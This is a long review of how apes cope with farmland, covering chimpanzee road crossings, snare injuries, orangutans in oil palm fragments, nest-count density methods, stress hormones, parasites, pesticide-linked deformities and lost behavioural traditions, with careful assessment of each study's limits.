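The chimpanzees at Bossou cross two roads to reach their food. One was 3 metres wide and used mostly by pedestrians, and the other was 12 metres wide and carried trucks, cars and motorbikes. *Road crossing in chimpanzees* (Hockings, Anderson and Matsuzawa, 2006) compares how the group, then 12 animals, crossed each road. The group waited an average of 180 seconds at the large road and 24 seconds at the small one, measured from when the first chimpanzee arrived to scan the road until the last one left the forest edge. Vehicles and people each lengthened the wait at the large road, but people did not affect it at the small one.

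An adult male led 18 of the 28 crossings. The highest-ranking (alpha) male came last more often than chance would predict, particularly on the large road. When only one other adult male was present, the alpha male led half of the large-road crossings, so fear does not explain why he usually stayed back. The researchers concluded that dominant animals cooperate to protect the group. The observations fit that conclusion, but the group had only three adult males, and their personalities may explain much of the pattern.

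Chimpanzees at Sebitoli cross a highway that carries about 89 vehicles an hour. *Chimpanzees facing a dangerous situation* (2015) reports that, in 122 crossings by individual animals, more than 90% looked right and left before and while crossing. Immature animals, badly injured ones and mothers with young crossed less often than healthy adults.

The largest set of observations comes from Bulindi, where *Running the Risk* (Tellier, Druelle and colleagues, 2025) analysed films of 129 group road crossings by chimpanzees over 38 months. Road authorities had widened and paved the road in 2018, and vehicles could reach 120 kilometres an hour on some stretches. The table gives the estimated chance that a chimpanzee showed each behaviour during a crossing.

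| Behaviour | Males aged 10 or over | Females aged 10 or over | Young aged 4 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed at the front or rear | 41% | 30% | 11% |
| Ran or moved fast | 21% | 61% | 85% |
| Checked traffic, held back or retreated | 88% | 81% | 67% |
| Waited for, guarded or reassured others | 36% | 21% | 8% |

As at Bossou, males took the exposed positions and did most to protect the others, though two males accounted for 36 of the males' 53 protective acts. Young chimpanzees ran but checked for traffic least, and Tellier and colleagues thought they might be the most likely to be hit. In one film, a young male escaped only because a driver had noticed the chimpanzees ahead of him and braked.

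The Bulindi chimpanzees' caution rose with danger less consistently than it had at Bossou. They moved faster when there was more traffic, but they did not wait longer, check more or choose quieter times of day. They made 80 of the 129 crossings on a 200-metre stretch that lay between two speed humps and had good plant cover. The other 49 were on a longer stretch with bends and faster vehicles, where the chimpanzees waited and checked less.

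Tellier and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees hurried on the stretch with faster traffic because it had little plant cover and they did not want to stand in the open near people. If so, their fear of people made them less careful about cars. Plant cover may also explain why they preferred the stretch between the speed humps, whether or not they had noticed that vehicles slowed down there.

The waiting times at Bulindi and Bossou are not directly comparable, because Tellier and colleagues timed each animal from when the leader stepped onto the road. Their field assistants also sometimes slowed the traffic or asked pedestrians to wait. This had no measurable effect on the chimpanzees' caution, but having familiar people nearby may have made the chimpanzees feel safer.

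At another site, a single cyclist passing on a much safer dirt road was enough to make bonobos run or leap from tree to tree, whereas males at Bulindi sometimes sat down in the middle of the highway. An ape's fear of a road evidently depends on what the ape is used to as well as on how dangerous the road is.

Few apes are known to have been killed on roads. A taxi killed an adult female chimpanzee at Bulindi before the road was upgraded, and *Apes in the Anthropocene* reported no known deaths or injuries from road crossing at Bossou. Vehicles on the Sebitoli highway killed animals of six primate species in one year, but this is not a count of chimpanzee deaths. Even one death matters in a group as small as Bulindi's, which had five or six adult females during the study by Tellier and colleagues.

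### Recognising and disarming snares

A snare is a noose, usually of wire, that tightens as the animal pulls away. Hunters and farmers in ape range mostly set snares for cane rats, small antelopes and bush pigs, and catch apes by accident. (The steel traps that some farmers use against crop raiders are a separate danger.) In one common type, the hunter bends a sapling, ties it down with a cord as a spring, and hides the noose under leaves. When an animal steps on the trigger, the sapling springs up and pulls the wire tight.

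Some chimpanzees at Bossou recognise these snares and try to disarm them. In *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees*, Ohashi and Matsuzawa describe six attempts, two of them successful, by five males ranging from juveniles to adults. They argue that this behaviour helps explain why snare injuries are so rare at Bossou, even though many people there set snares. They also argue that younger chimpanzees probably learned it from others in the group.

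Two successes seem too few to explain such a low rate of injury. People have also made Bossou safer. The authorities banned snares from the centre of the chimpanzees' range after one maimed a young female's leg in 1989. Some villagers kept setting them, but researchers remove those they find. Nobody has measured how much of the safety is due to the chimpanzees themselves.

*A Wild Chimpanzee Uses a Stick to Disable a Snare at Bossou* (Sugiyama and Humle, 2011) describes an encounter in August 2005, when the 14-year-old alpha male came across a snare and gave an alarm call. The others froze and looked where he was looking. He picked up a stick about 30 centimetres long and beat the leaves in front of the bent sapling, but the stick was too short to reach the hidden wire. After two minutes a guide came closer to see, and the chimpanzee walked away, leaving the snare set. He had recognised the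 danger, probably from the sapling and the cord, but could not tell where the noose was.

Chimpanzees at Budongo in Uganda and at Taï have taken snares off other chimpanzees' limbs, and bonobos have tried to do the same with mixed success. Some mountain gorillas at Karisoke, in Rwanda, threaten or bite group members that go near a snare. Yet Hockings and colleagues report that 16% of the Karisoke gorillas and 21% of the Budongo chimpanzees have snare injuries to their limbs.

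The share is higher at Sebitoli, where Krief and colleagues found deformities or scars from snares in 26 (36%) of the 72 chimpanzees they could recognise. Eight animals had lost at least part of a limb. At Sonso, a community in the Budongo Forest, the share depends on which chimpanzees are counted. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* reports that 14 of 81 chimpanzees had permanent hand disabilities from snares in 2007. *Snare removal by a chimpanzee of the Sonso community, Budongo Forest (Uganda)* reports that about 30% of adults had snare injuries, even though staff were removing about 220 snares a month from the forest.

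These figures leave out apes that died in a snare or later from the wound, so a community could have few injured members either because snares nearby are rare or because they are often fatal. The figures also include injuries from any point in an ape's life, so they do not show how often apes are caught now.

Many of the survivors adapt well. Mountain gorillas normally need both hands for the six steps of preparing nettles to eat, but injured ones manage with a foot, the mouth or the stump of a hand. But chimpanzees snared when young grow up smaller than others, according to *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa*. ASU News' *ASU primatology, snare removal program supports chimpanzee conservation* (2024) reports that snared chimpanzees are less safe in the canopy and run more slowly, which exposes them to attack by other chimpanzees.

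### What apes cannot learn in time

All these tactics depend on the ape getting a warning it can survive. For example, when a farmer shouts or throws a stone, the chimpanzee leaves and comes back after dark. A chimpanzee gets no such warning of a well-hidden noose, and after stepping in one it may not get another chance to avoid them. Around the Kalinzu forest in Uganda, hunters make snares for bush pigs from thick steel wire or strands of winch cable. Chimpanzees often cannot free themselves from these snares, according to *Snare Removal Project*.

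Learning from others can partly make up for this. An ape that hears an alarm call beside a snare, or sees a companion caught, can learn without being hurt. But another ape in the group has to recognise the danger first, and young animals may come across it when no experienced adult is near. At Bulindi, 34 of the 190 parties and subgroups that crossed the road included young chimpanzees without their mothers, some only four or five years old.

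Experience can also mislead apes when a danger changes. The Bulindi chimpanzees had crossed their road for generations before it was paved. Tellier and colleagues think this familiarity explains why the chimpanzees were less wary than expected, and warn that further safe crossings could make them even less careful.

A rare danger is especially hard to learn from. Suppose one crossing in 5,000 is fatal (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one). A chimpanzee that crossed three times a week would have about a 3% chance of dying on the road each year. Nearly every year would pass safely, so it would have little reason to become more careful. But at that rate, the road alone would kill about a third of young females before they reached 14, roughly the age of first birth. The films from Bulindi cover about 1,100 crossings by individual chimpanzees, far too few to rule out a risk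 of that size.

People can remove some dangers that apes cannot learn to avoid. At Ngogo, another community in Kibale, snares caught 12 chimpanzees in the period before researchers and their staff began removing the snares in 2011, and only one afterwards. ASU News reports that this chimpanzee, an adult male, too needed people to take the wire off.

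## How apes range and nest among plantations and forest fragments

Apes need somewhere to sleep, shade, and wild food when no crop is ripe, and a large plantation provides little of this. On Borneo and Sumatra the main plantation crop is oil palm, which companies grow in long rows with few other plants. Orangutans eat the young shoots and ripe fruit, but these cannot sustain such a large animal. They also nest in the palms, but seem to prefer other trees, which are taller and probably safer. They depend on nearby forest for the rest of their diet, shade and cover from people.

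### Orangutans among the palms

In a 2015 study, the conservation group Hutan and the Sabah Wildlife Department examined how far orangutans go into mature plantations on the Lower Kinabatangan. They surveyed the estates by helicopter in 2008 and 2012, looking for forest patches with nests. In one estate beside natural forest, they also walked five lines totalling 2,850 metres and checked the same 15 trees and about 1,700 palms two or three times a month.

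Over 42 checks, the researchers found 36 nests in palms and four in other trees. Because palms were far more numerous, any one of the other trees was about 12 times as likely as any one palm to hold a nest, though four nests are too few for a precise ratio. The palm nests were on average 62 metres from the nearest forest or clump of trees, and none was more than 150 metres away. Leaves that orangutans had broken while travelling or feeding were found as far as 400 metres into the palms. The researchers also reported that about 90% of all signs of orangutans were within 50 metres of forest. This is hard to reconcile with their average for nests, but both figures show that the animals stayed close to forest or clumps of trees.

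In July 2012 the estate's owner dug a dry trench, two to five metres wide, between the palms and the forest to keep elephants out. In the following months the surveyors found no sign of orangutans on their lines, so the orangutans had evidently been coming in from the forest rather than living among the palms.

The team also interviewed 560 plantation workers, using photographs to check that they could tell an orangutan from a monkey. Of the 156 who passed and had seen an orangutan, 141 had seen one in or beside the plantations, which is 90% of that group but only a quarter of everyone interviewed. Forty-two had seen an orangutan in unbroken oil palm, and in 25 of those cases it was on the ground. The sightings included 12 of mothers with clinging infants and 14 of flanged males, the fully developed males with broad cheek pads. More than two-thirds of the 141 said orangutans did no harm to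 mature palms beyond breaking leaves.

### Mothers in forest fragments

Within an estate, orangutans are safest in forest fragments, which are patches cut off from larger forest by cleared land. *Importance of Small Forest Fragments in Agricultural Landscapes for Maintaining Orangutan Metapopulations* (Ancrenaz et al., 2021) reports signs of orangutans in more than 120 fragments across Borneo, each smaller than 500 hectares, which is about the largest area a female uses in most places.

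The total combines 76 fragments in eastern Sabah where surveyors saw nests from helicopters in 2008 and 50 others where surveyors found signs on the ground in 2019 and 2020. Because it spans 12 years, it doesn't show how many fragments orangutans use today. In the Kinabatangan, people had cleared or begun to clear 17 of the 32 original fragments by 2012. Orangutans had nested in 11 or 12 of the remaining 15 (the published counts differ). On the Sugut floodplain, crews saw nests in 15 fragments. They returned to seven of these ten years later and found nests in all seven.

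The ground survey covered 70 fragments in nine oil palm estates and found signs of orangutans in 50. Surveyors confirmed an adult female with young in 21 fragments, which is 42% of those with signs and 30% of all those surveyed. Size alone does not seem to decide which fragments orangutans use, because the fragments with signs averaged 57 hectares and the 20 without signs averaged 81.

Ancrenaz and colleagues describe the mothers in these 21 fragments as long-term residents. A rapid survey alone cannot show this, although some of the young were already several years old. Better evidence comes from the Kinabatangan, where at least eight females have survived for more than ten years in isolated fragments of less than 50 hectares and each raised an infant.

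### Males between the fragments

The same researchers argue that orangutans in scattered fragments belong to a metapopulation, a set of separate populations that persist because animals move between them. A female would stay in one fragment, or use several that were once part of her forest range. Males would cross the palms, mate with her and move on, bringing in genes from elsewhere. Her sons would leave and might breed in another fragment or in a large forest.

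Most of the orangutans people see among the palms are males, and some in the Kinabatangan have travelled up to five kilometres between patches. Females in isolated fragments have infants, which suggests that males reach them, though Ancrenaz and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. Paternity tests could show whether many males do so or only a few. If the fragments link larger populations, rescue groups, which often move orangutans elsewhere, could break those links.

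What happens to daughters is less clear. Young females prefer to settle beside their mothers, but a female on Borneo uses 40 to 600 hectares, so many fragments have no room for a second female. A daughter who cannot find space nearby must cross the plantation or go without offspring. A fragment where this keeps happening could be a sink, where deaths exceed births and apes remain only as long as others move in.

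In *Orangutan movement and population dynamics across human-modified landscapes*, Seaman, Voigt and colleagues (2021) used a computer model to simulate female orangutans across 208,000 hectares of southern Sabah. Each simulation covered 100 years under one of four plans for how much forest to keep. A female left her patch only when it was full, then moved in steps of 30 metres until she settled or died.

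| Forest kept | Dispersing females that died on the way | Dispersing females that settled in a new patch | Females in the farmed area after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly protected reserves only | 46% | 13% | fewer than 1 |
| Reserves, steep slopes and 20-metre strips beside rivers | 44% | 18% | 20 |
| Patches chosen under the rules for certified palm oil | 36% | 30% | 181 |
| Larger patches and 45-metre strips beside rivers | 35% | 32% | 214 |

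Extra patches gave females more places to settle and served as stepping stones that shortened the dangerous stretches. Under the plan with narrow river strips, females moved into three patches but never successfully dispersed from them, so those patches may have been sinks.

The simulation shows how a metapopulation could work, but not that one exists. Its survival rate for females, 97 to 99% a year from their second year to the age of 41, was based on figures that specialists had compiled for Bornean orangutans in general. Nobody has measured survival in oil palm fragments, where people might kill more orangutans. The model also excluded patches smaller than 122 hectares, although the fragments where surveyors found mothers averaged 71 hectares.

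Its results also depend on the danger of crossing. The researchers assumed a 0.1% chance of death at each step, which gives a female about a 15% chance of dying on a straight walk of five kilometres. At 1% per step, the chance would be 81%. Raising the risk to that level reduced the largest simulated population by only 12%, probably because so few females left home. The model left out males, which travel more and so could be affected more by heavier losses on the way.

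### What a nest count measures

The simulation's starting densities came from the earlier nest survey in Sabah by Seaman and colleagues. They estimated 2.32 orangutans per square kilometre in continuous logged forest, 2.35 in patches left after loggers had taken the last valuable trees, and 0.82, about a third as many, in forest remnants in oil palm estates.

On one survey line, for example, surveyors walked 1.6 kilometres through an estate remnant and saw 13 nests. People tend to miss nests far from the line, so the researchers used the distances of the nests they saw to estimate an effective search width of 14.7 metres on each side. The line thus covered about 0.047 square kilometres, which gives 276 nests per square kilometre. Dividing this by 220, the number of standing nests each orangutan accounts for, gives about 1.3 orangutans per square kilometre.

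The average of 0.82 applies to the forest remnants, not to the palms around them. Suppose remnants covered a tenth (an invented share) of an estate of 100 square kilometres. They would hold about eight orangutans, compared with 232 in 100 square kilometres of logged forest.

The latest logging may have harmed the apes even though their densities were similar in the two kinds of logged forest. That logging had ended only two to five years before the survey, too soon for a fall in births to have much effect on the number of nests.

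Density estimates from nest counts are most likely to be wrong when researchers do not know how long nests last. Seaman and colleagues had no local measurement, so they used 259 days, a figure from a similar forest at Gunung Palung, elsewhere on Borneo. Other estimates from the island range from 202 to 602 days. Using 202 days would raise the estimated density in the remnants from 0.82 to 1.05, and using 602 days would lower it to 0.35.

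The comparison between habitats is more reliable because an error that affects them all equally cancels out. It would be wrong only if nests disappeared much faster in the remnants. Nests there would have had to last only about 92 days for the remnants to have had as many orangutans as the logged forest. The Hutan team found that nests in oil palms lasted 97 days on average, but the nests in this survey were in patches of forest. Faster decay could explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

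Chimpanzee nests also decay at different rates. *Decay rates of arboreal and terrestrial nests of Eastern chimpanzees* (2023), a study in Uganda's Bugoma forest, reports that nests on the ground may decay at a different rate from nests in trees, which would affect density estimates for chimpanzees that sleep on the ground. Rainfall, tree species and nest height all affected decay at a site in Senegal, where *Updating Chimpanzee Nesting Data at Mount Assirik (Niokolo Koba National Park, Senegal)* found that nests disappeared faster than at other chimpanzee sites. Counts can also be too low where apes reuse old nests, because the usual calculation assumes that each animal builds about one new nest a day.

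Researchers can avoid the decay problem by marking the nests they find and returning to count only new ones, but this takes much more work. Drones and image recognition may speed up the search. Simon, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Bornean orangutan nest identification using computer vision and deep learning models*, trained four models on drone images from two reserves in Sabah. The best model distinguished images with nests from images without them with more than 99% accuracy. But the researchers had cropped some images around single nests, which made the task easier than finding nests in a wide view of the canopy. Even with a perfect count of standing nests, researchers would still have to work out how long each one had been there.

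Plantation workers' sightings can show where orangutans range without relying on nests. *Citizen science-based biodiversity monitoring in oil palm plantations* (Maharani, Nardiyono and colleagues, 2026) draws on 148,286 wildlife observations that 3,950 employees of an Indonesian company recorded over five years. The researchers used repeated visits to each site to separate the chance that a species was there from the chance that somebody noticed it, for orangutans among other species. This method measures how widely orangutans range over an estate but not how many there are, because a few animals that travel a lot could produce the same result as many that stay put.

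### Chimpanzees in eucalyptus and shrinking forest

In western Uganda, many small farms have replaced the forest between the Budongo and Bugoma reserves. In *Surviving at the extreme*, McLennan, Hintz and colleagues (2021) studied Wagaisa, one of the chimpanzee communities there. From March to May 2018 they mapped every place where they saw the chimpanzees or found signs of them, and they checked the map against later monitoring. The smallest simple outline around all these places covered at least 43 square kilometres, compared with 25 at Bulindi. Such outlines may include land the chimpanzees never visit.

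The areas the chimpanzees used most centred on eucalyptus plantations and widely scattered forest patches of two to eight hectares. McLennan and colleagues found no evidence that the farmland limited where the chimpanzees went. The chimpanzees may have to travel far because their food and sleeping trees are so spread out, so their large range is not a sign of good habitat.

Forty per cent of the Wagaisa chimpanzee community's nests were in eucalyptus, an introduced tree that farmers grow for timber and fuel. Chimpanzees there had been using it for some years. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Flexibly Use Introduced Species for Nesting and Bark Feeding* (McCarthy, Lester and Stanford, 2016) reports 881 nests recorded across the region in 2012 and 2013, with more in eucalyptus (180, or 20%) than in any other tree. All 180 were in the ranges of two communities, one of them Wagaisa, where eucalyptus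 plantations with nests made up only about 2% of the forest cover.

The 20% may overstate how often chimpanzees chose eucalyptus, because only 14% of fresh nests were in eucalyptus. Nests there may stay visible for longer. The plantations were also close to natural forest, 48 metres away on average and never more than 240, so these chimpanzees, like the orangutans in the palms, slept in planted trees but stayed near the forest.

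The chimpanzees at Bulindi changed their nesting in a different way after landowners cleared about 80% of the forest in seven years. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Adapt Their Nesting Behavior after Large-Scale Forest Clearance*, Van Dijk and colleagues (2021) compared nests from before and after the clearance. They found that the chimpanzees nested lower, in shorter trees, and reused more of their nests. The chimpanzees kept choosing much the same kinds of tree, and nested in introduced species less often than before. Planted trees therefore don't automatically replace native ones, even for chimpanzees that have lost most of their forest.

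More of the Bulindi chimpanzees also nested together after the clearing, although the community had shrunk by about a fifth. They may have had fewer places to sleep, felt safer in company, or gathered because they were eating more crops. The comparison cannot show which of these mattered, because all three changed over the same years. More reuse of nests would make a standard nest count too low, which could exaggerate the decline of a community in shrinking forest.

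In a year of observations, chimpanzees at Bossou also preferred mature forest for feeding, travelling, resting and socialising, although only one small patch was left. When they fed outside the fields, they preferred places more than 200 metres from cultivated land.

A chimpanzee community can range widely and still be isolated from others. Females have to provide the link between communities, because males stay where they were born. Only two females joined the Bulindi community between 2012 and 2024, according to the IUCN site profile, which attributes this to the clearing of riverside forest that they could once have followed. The same gap between forests may therefore affect orangutans and chimpanzees differently. A male orangutan who crosses it can father young on the other side and leave again, but a young female chimpanzee has to cross and then be accepted by an unfamiliar community.

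### Swamps in place of forest

Some chimpanzees live with almost no forest. Garriga, Marco and colleagues (2019), in *Factors influencing wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes verus) relative abundance*, studied about 91 square kilometres of south-western Sierra Leone where forest covered less than 1% of the land. Farmland, including fields left to regrow, covered 73%, freshwater swamp 17% and mangrove 7.5%. The oil palms there are scattered and half-wild. Farmers spare them when burning land for planting, and chimpanzees eat from them and nest in them.

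The researchers set motion-triggered cameras at 27 places for eight months in the dry seasons of 2016 and 2017. The cameras recorded chimpanzees 44 times, at 12 places, and people 65 times, at 16 places. Both appeared at eight places. The researchers then calculated relative abundance, meaning how often chimpanzees passed one camera compared with another. This measure does not show how many chimpanzees there were, because one animal passing ten times counts the same as ten animals passing once.

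Chimpanzees appeared more often near swamps and less often near roads. Distance to villages and the number of people on camera made no detectable difference. The swamps are uncultivated and hard for people to enter, so they probably give chimpanzees the cover that forest provides elsewhere. The chimpanzees were most active early and late in the day, while people were busiest around noon.

The evidence on swamps and roads is fairly weak. The final model explained 43% of the variation between cameras, but most of that came from a term for the similarity of neighbouring places, whatever its cause. Roads and swamps added only about nine of the 43 percentage points. The finding on roads is also the reverse of the one from Cantanhez. The roads there ran close to the main forest, so what lies beside a road may matter more than the road itself. The cameras in Sierra Leone ran only in the dry season,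 and the chimpanzees may use the land differently when it rains.

Garriga and colleagues doubt that chimpanzees would stay if a company turned the area into an oil palm plantation. The plantation would grow the same palm species they already depend on, but the chimpanzees would lose the swamps and the other plants between the palms.

### Residents, visitors and survivors

A nest in a forest fragment may belong to a resident mother, a male who slept there once, or an animal that has not bred since people cleared the surrounding forest. Observers cannot tell which from the nest alone, and they can tell from camera images or workers' sightings only if someone recognises the individual animals.

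Researchers can separate these cases by following known individuals. The eight long-term mothers on the Kinabatangan are the strongest evidence that orangutans do more than pass through. By 2021 Hutan had worked there for 22 years, long enough for a female born at the start to have had an infant of her own. Yet Ancrenaz and colleagues say it is still unclear whether young females from isolated fragments can move out and settle elsewhere, or how orangutans in small fragments would find enough food in a long drought.

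Companies fell ageing oil palms and replant every 20 to 30 years, and for several years afterwards orangutans have no mature crowns to nest in or travel through. Orangutans also damage young palms far more than mature ones, so workers who ignored the apes for decades may have more reason to drive them away.

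## Stress, parasites, chemicals and lost traditions

Apes can live for years among farms and still be in poorer health, or show fewer kinds of behaviour, than apes in undisturbed forest. These effects are harder to establish than deaths from traps and traffic, because sick apes often show no outward signs. Nobody has yet shown that stress, gut parasites, pesticides or lost traditions reduce births or survival among apes on farmland. The best evidence that these factors can kill comes from chimpanzees in parks and from monkeys.

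### Stress hormones in dung

When an ape is frightened, injured or short of food, its adrenal glands release glucocorticoids, hormones such as cortisol that help the body cope. The body breaks these hormones down and excretes the products in urine and dung. Researchers collect fresh dung, preserve it quickly because the hormone products decay within hours, and measure the concentration of these products with antibodies that bind to them. The result reflects the past few days at most, so researchers can learn little from one sample about an ape's usual state. A short rise in these hormones is useful, but levels that stay high can weaken the immune system and interfere with reproduction.

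The measurement also needs checking in each species to confirm that it rises after a stressful event. Eckardt, Stoinski and colleagues (2016) did this in wild gorillas using a naturally occurring stressor, in *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*.

The IUCN profile of Bulindi cites a 2019 study that compared stress hormone concentrations in chimpanzees there and in little-disturbed parts of the Budongo Forest. Concentrations were substantially higher at Bulindi, where chimpanzees face hostile people, dogs, traffic and noise. The two places are only about 25 kilometres apart and have the same subspecies, so neither climate nor subspecies is likely to explain the difference.

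Other explanations are harder to exclude. *Shared community effects and the non-genetic maternal environment shape cortisol levels* (Tkaczynski, Mafessoni and colleagues, 2023), a study of 170 wild chimpanzees, found that an animal's community affects its cortisol. Bulindi might therefore differ from a forest community for reasons unrelated to farming. Diet could also matter, because cultivated fruit is lower in fibre. Chimpanzees that eat a lot of it may produce less dung, so the same amount of hormone products would be more concentrated. Human disturbance probably contributes to the difference, but estimating how much would require samples from several farmland and forest communities, or from one community before and after people cleared its forest.

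The clearest link between these hormones and early death in a wild primate comes from baboons. Campos (2023), in *STRESS AND DEATH*, analysed 14,173 hormone measurements from 242 adult females. Females with high levels, either at the time or added up over their lives, were more likely to die. The analysis predicted that a female whose levels stayed near the top of the range for her age would live 5.4 years less than one whose levels stayed near the bottom. Illness may have raised some of the baboons' levels, so stress may not have caused all of the difference. Bulindi has only about 20 chimpanzees, too few for a similar analysis.

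Some stress may also outlast the event that caused it. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* cites research on wild and sanctuary apes that found losing a mother early in life affected later behaviour, cognition and stress, although some of these effects may fade. When people kill a mother, any young that survive her may therefore be harmed later in life.

### Worms and bacteria

Chimpanzees at Bulindi have many chances to catch infections from people and livestock. All three use the same forest streams, and villagers sometimes defecate at the edges of gardens. Researchers once found a chimpanzee's knuckle print in fresh human excrement.

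McLennan, Hasegawa and colleagues (2017), in *Gastrointestinal parasite infections and self-medication in wild chimpanzees surviving in degraded forest*, examined 432 dung samples from the community, which then had 19 members. They found 16 kinds of gut organism, some harmless or even helpful to digestion, and 99% of samples contained at least one. Three worms that can cause disease were common: threadworms (58% of samples), nodular worms (48%) and hookworms (44%).

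These figures do not show that farmland made the chimpanzees sicker. Researchers have recorded similar or higher rates at Gombe and Mahale, two national parks in Tanzania, and in Budongo. Every parasite that the team could identify to genus or species also infects chimpanzees in less disturbed places. Only *Giardia*, a microscopic parasite that causes diarrhoea in people, probably came from outside the forest, possibly from human or livestock dung. It appeared in 1.6% of samples.

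Cibot, McLennan and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Evidence for Giardia intestinalis, Cryptosporidium spp. and Microsporidia Infections in Humans*, later tested 137 samples from Bulindi for *Giardia* and two other groups of microscopic parasites. The samples included 43 from people, 34 from cows, goats and pigs, and 30 from chimpanzees. The researchers found *Giardia* in two people and a cow, and another of the parasites in two people and a goat, but none in the chimpanzees. An earlier study around Kibale National Park found *Giardia* in 41% of human samples, though it used a more sensitive test. Villagers and livestock at Bulindi regularly receive deworming drugs, which may have kept the parasites rare. Treating people and livestock may therefore also protect apes.

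Closeness to people does seem to increase infection at some other sites. *Giardia* was most common among chimpanzees in the fragmented parts of Cantanhez. Of two chimpanzee groups in Kibale, the one with more human disturbance in its range had more hookworm-like eggs.

The evidence on bacteria at Bulindi is more worrying. McLennan, Mori and colleagues (2018), in *Zoonotic Enterobacterial Pathogens Detected in Wild Chimpanzees*, tested 15 chimpanzees for bacteria that cause severe diarrhoea in people. Four were infected, some with more than one kind. One had *Salmonella*, three had a dangerous form of *E. coli*, and three had *Shigella* or a closely related *E. coli*. Three of the four adult and adolescent males were infected, but only one of the eight females of similar age. This could be because males enter villages more often, but with so few animals it could also be chance.

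The researchers did not test people or livestock, so they could not show where the bacteria came from. The infected chimpanzees did not appear ill, apart from some loose dung. There is clearer evidence that respiratory infections from people have killed wild apes. A flu-like epidemic struck the chimpanzees at Bossou in 2003.

### Swallowing leaves to expel worms

Chimpanzees partly treat worm infections by swallowing bristly leaves whole. The leaves pass through undigested and seem to irritate the gut, so that it empties faster and flushes out adult nodular worms before they can produce more eggs.

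*High Frequency of Leaf Swallowing and Its Relationship to Intestinal Parasite Expulsion* (McLennan and Huffman, 2012) reports whole leaves in 10.4% of dung samples at Bulindi, compared with 0.4–4.0% at other sites. The 2017 study found them about as often in samples collected five years later. The last row of the table shows how many samples would contain both leaves and worms if the two were unrelated.

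| Dung samples at Bulindi | 2007–2008 | 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected by eye | 1,436 | 406 |
| With whole leaves | 149 | 48 |
| With adult nodular worms | 12 | 10 |
| With both | 4 | 4 |
| Expected with both by chance | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Leaves and worms occurred together in the samples about three times as often as chance would predict, which supports the idea that the leaves help to expel worms. But nearly all the samples with leaves contained no visible worms, whereas at Mahale five of the six samples with leaves contained them.

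McLennan and Huffman suggested that the Bulindi chimpanzees swallow leaves so often because a changed habitat and frequent contact with people make them more vulnerable to parasites. The later survey gives this only weak support, since infection was no more widespread than at some forest sites. But the survey did not count the parasite eggs in each sample, so infections at Bulindi could still be heavier. The chimpanzees may also swallow leaves in response to any kind of gut pain. One loose stool sample from the bacterial study contained more than ten whole leaves along with *Shigella* or its relative.

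Heavy nodular worm infections have been associated with illness and death among chimpanzees at Mahale and Gombe. At Bulindi, a female killed by a vehicle had gut damage typical of these worms, but she was well nourished and had shown no signs of sickness in the month before she died. Many chimpanzees probably tolerate the worms, though even a mild infection could reduce the number of young a female raises.

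Some of the ways apes adapt to people may expose them to more parasites. Yersin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees with snare injuries encounter more parasites because they reuse old nests more often. The Bulindi chimpanzees also reused more nests after people cleared their forest. This change has caused no recorded harm, but it could also have exposed them to more parasites.

### Pesticides and facial deformity at Sebitoli

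Some chimpanzees at Sebitoli were born with malformed nostrils or a cleft lip. Of 66 chimpanzees that researchers monitored there, 16 had facial deformities, as did at least six of 35 baboons, according to Inhabitat's *Facial deformities in Uganda apes linked to pesticide use*.

Krief, Berny and colleagues (2017), in *Agricultural expansion as risk to endangered wildlife*, proposed that pesticides contribute to the deformities. Some of the pesticides used around Sebitoli interfere with thyroid hormones, which help guide development before birth. The researchers detected imidacloprid, an insecticide, on maize seed planted at the forest edge and in fish from the Sebitoli area, but found no pesticides in fish from the centre of the park. Water samples from Sebitoli contained 13 pesticides that may disrupt hormones, according to *Between forest and croplands*.

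The Natural History Museum's *Endangered chimpanzees contaminated with pesticides flame retardants* describes a study that found both kinds of pollutant in the dung of four primate species in Kibale, including chimpanzees. In females and young animals, the researchers linked the pollutants to higher levels of stress and reproductive hormones. This complicates the comparison between Bulindi and Budongo. Farmers at Bulindi commonly use pesticides and weedkillers, so chemicals as well as fear could have raised the chimpanzees' hormone levels there.

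The animals are exposed to pesticides, which could plausibly cause the deformities, but the evidence does not show that they did. A stronger test would be to compare how much of the chemicals mothers of deformed infants and other mothers took in during pregnancy. Relatives in one community could also share an inherited defect, but that explanation is less convincing now that a second species is affected. *Facial dysplasia in wild forest olive baboons (Papio anubis) in Sebitoli* identified 30 baboons with deformed noses or lips in 25,390 camera-trap clips. A shared cause in the environment seems more likely, but it need not be a pesticide.

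It is also unknown whether the deformities shorten lives. Ten of the 16 affected chimpanzees were under ten years old. This may be because exposure increased recently or because affected animals tend to die young, but a community with many young members could produce the same pattern.

Monkeys provide more direct evidence that plantations can kill young primates. A 12-year study in Peninsular Malaysia found that infant southern pig-tailed macaques were more likely to die if exposed to oil palm plantations, according to Mongabay's *Shocking mortality of infant macaques points to dangers of oil palm plantations* (2024). The researchers suspected pesticides but had no direct evidence that any particular chemical was responsible.

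### Fewer traditions where people are many

Apes learn some behaviour from others in their community, and these habits can become local traditions. For example, three neighbouring chimpanzee communities prefer different tools for cracking nuts, even though females often move between them. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* (Izar, van de Waal and Robbins, 2025) describes how people might erode such traditions. Hunting can leave young animals with fewer chances to learn from others, and breaking up the forest can stop habits from spreading between groups.

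In 2019, Hjalmar Kühl, Ammie Kalan and colleagues tested this idea with records from 144 chimpanzee communities of 31 behaviours, including fishing for termites, cracking nuts and extracting honey. They combined published reports with their own fieldwork at 46 locations, some of it done with camera traps. They scored human impact using population density, roads, rivers and forest cover, then compared it with the behaviours recorded in each community.

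On average, a behaviour was 88% less likely to occur where human impact was highest than where it was lowest. A behaviour found in half of the least disturbed communities would occur in about 6% of the most disturbed ones. This does not mean that any community had lost 88% of its traditions.

The study compared different communities at roughly the same time, so it does not directly show that any of them lost a behaviour, and some may never have had it. Izar and colleagues point out that more variable environments produce more kinds of behaviour in chimpanzees, and that comparisons between sites cannot show whether the animals learned a habit from one another. For example, chimpanzees may not crack nuts because there are no nut trees where they live.

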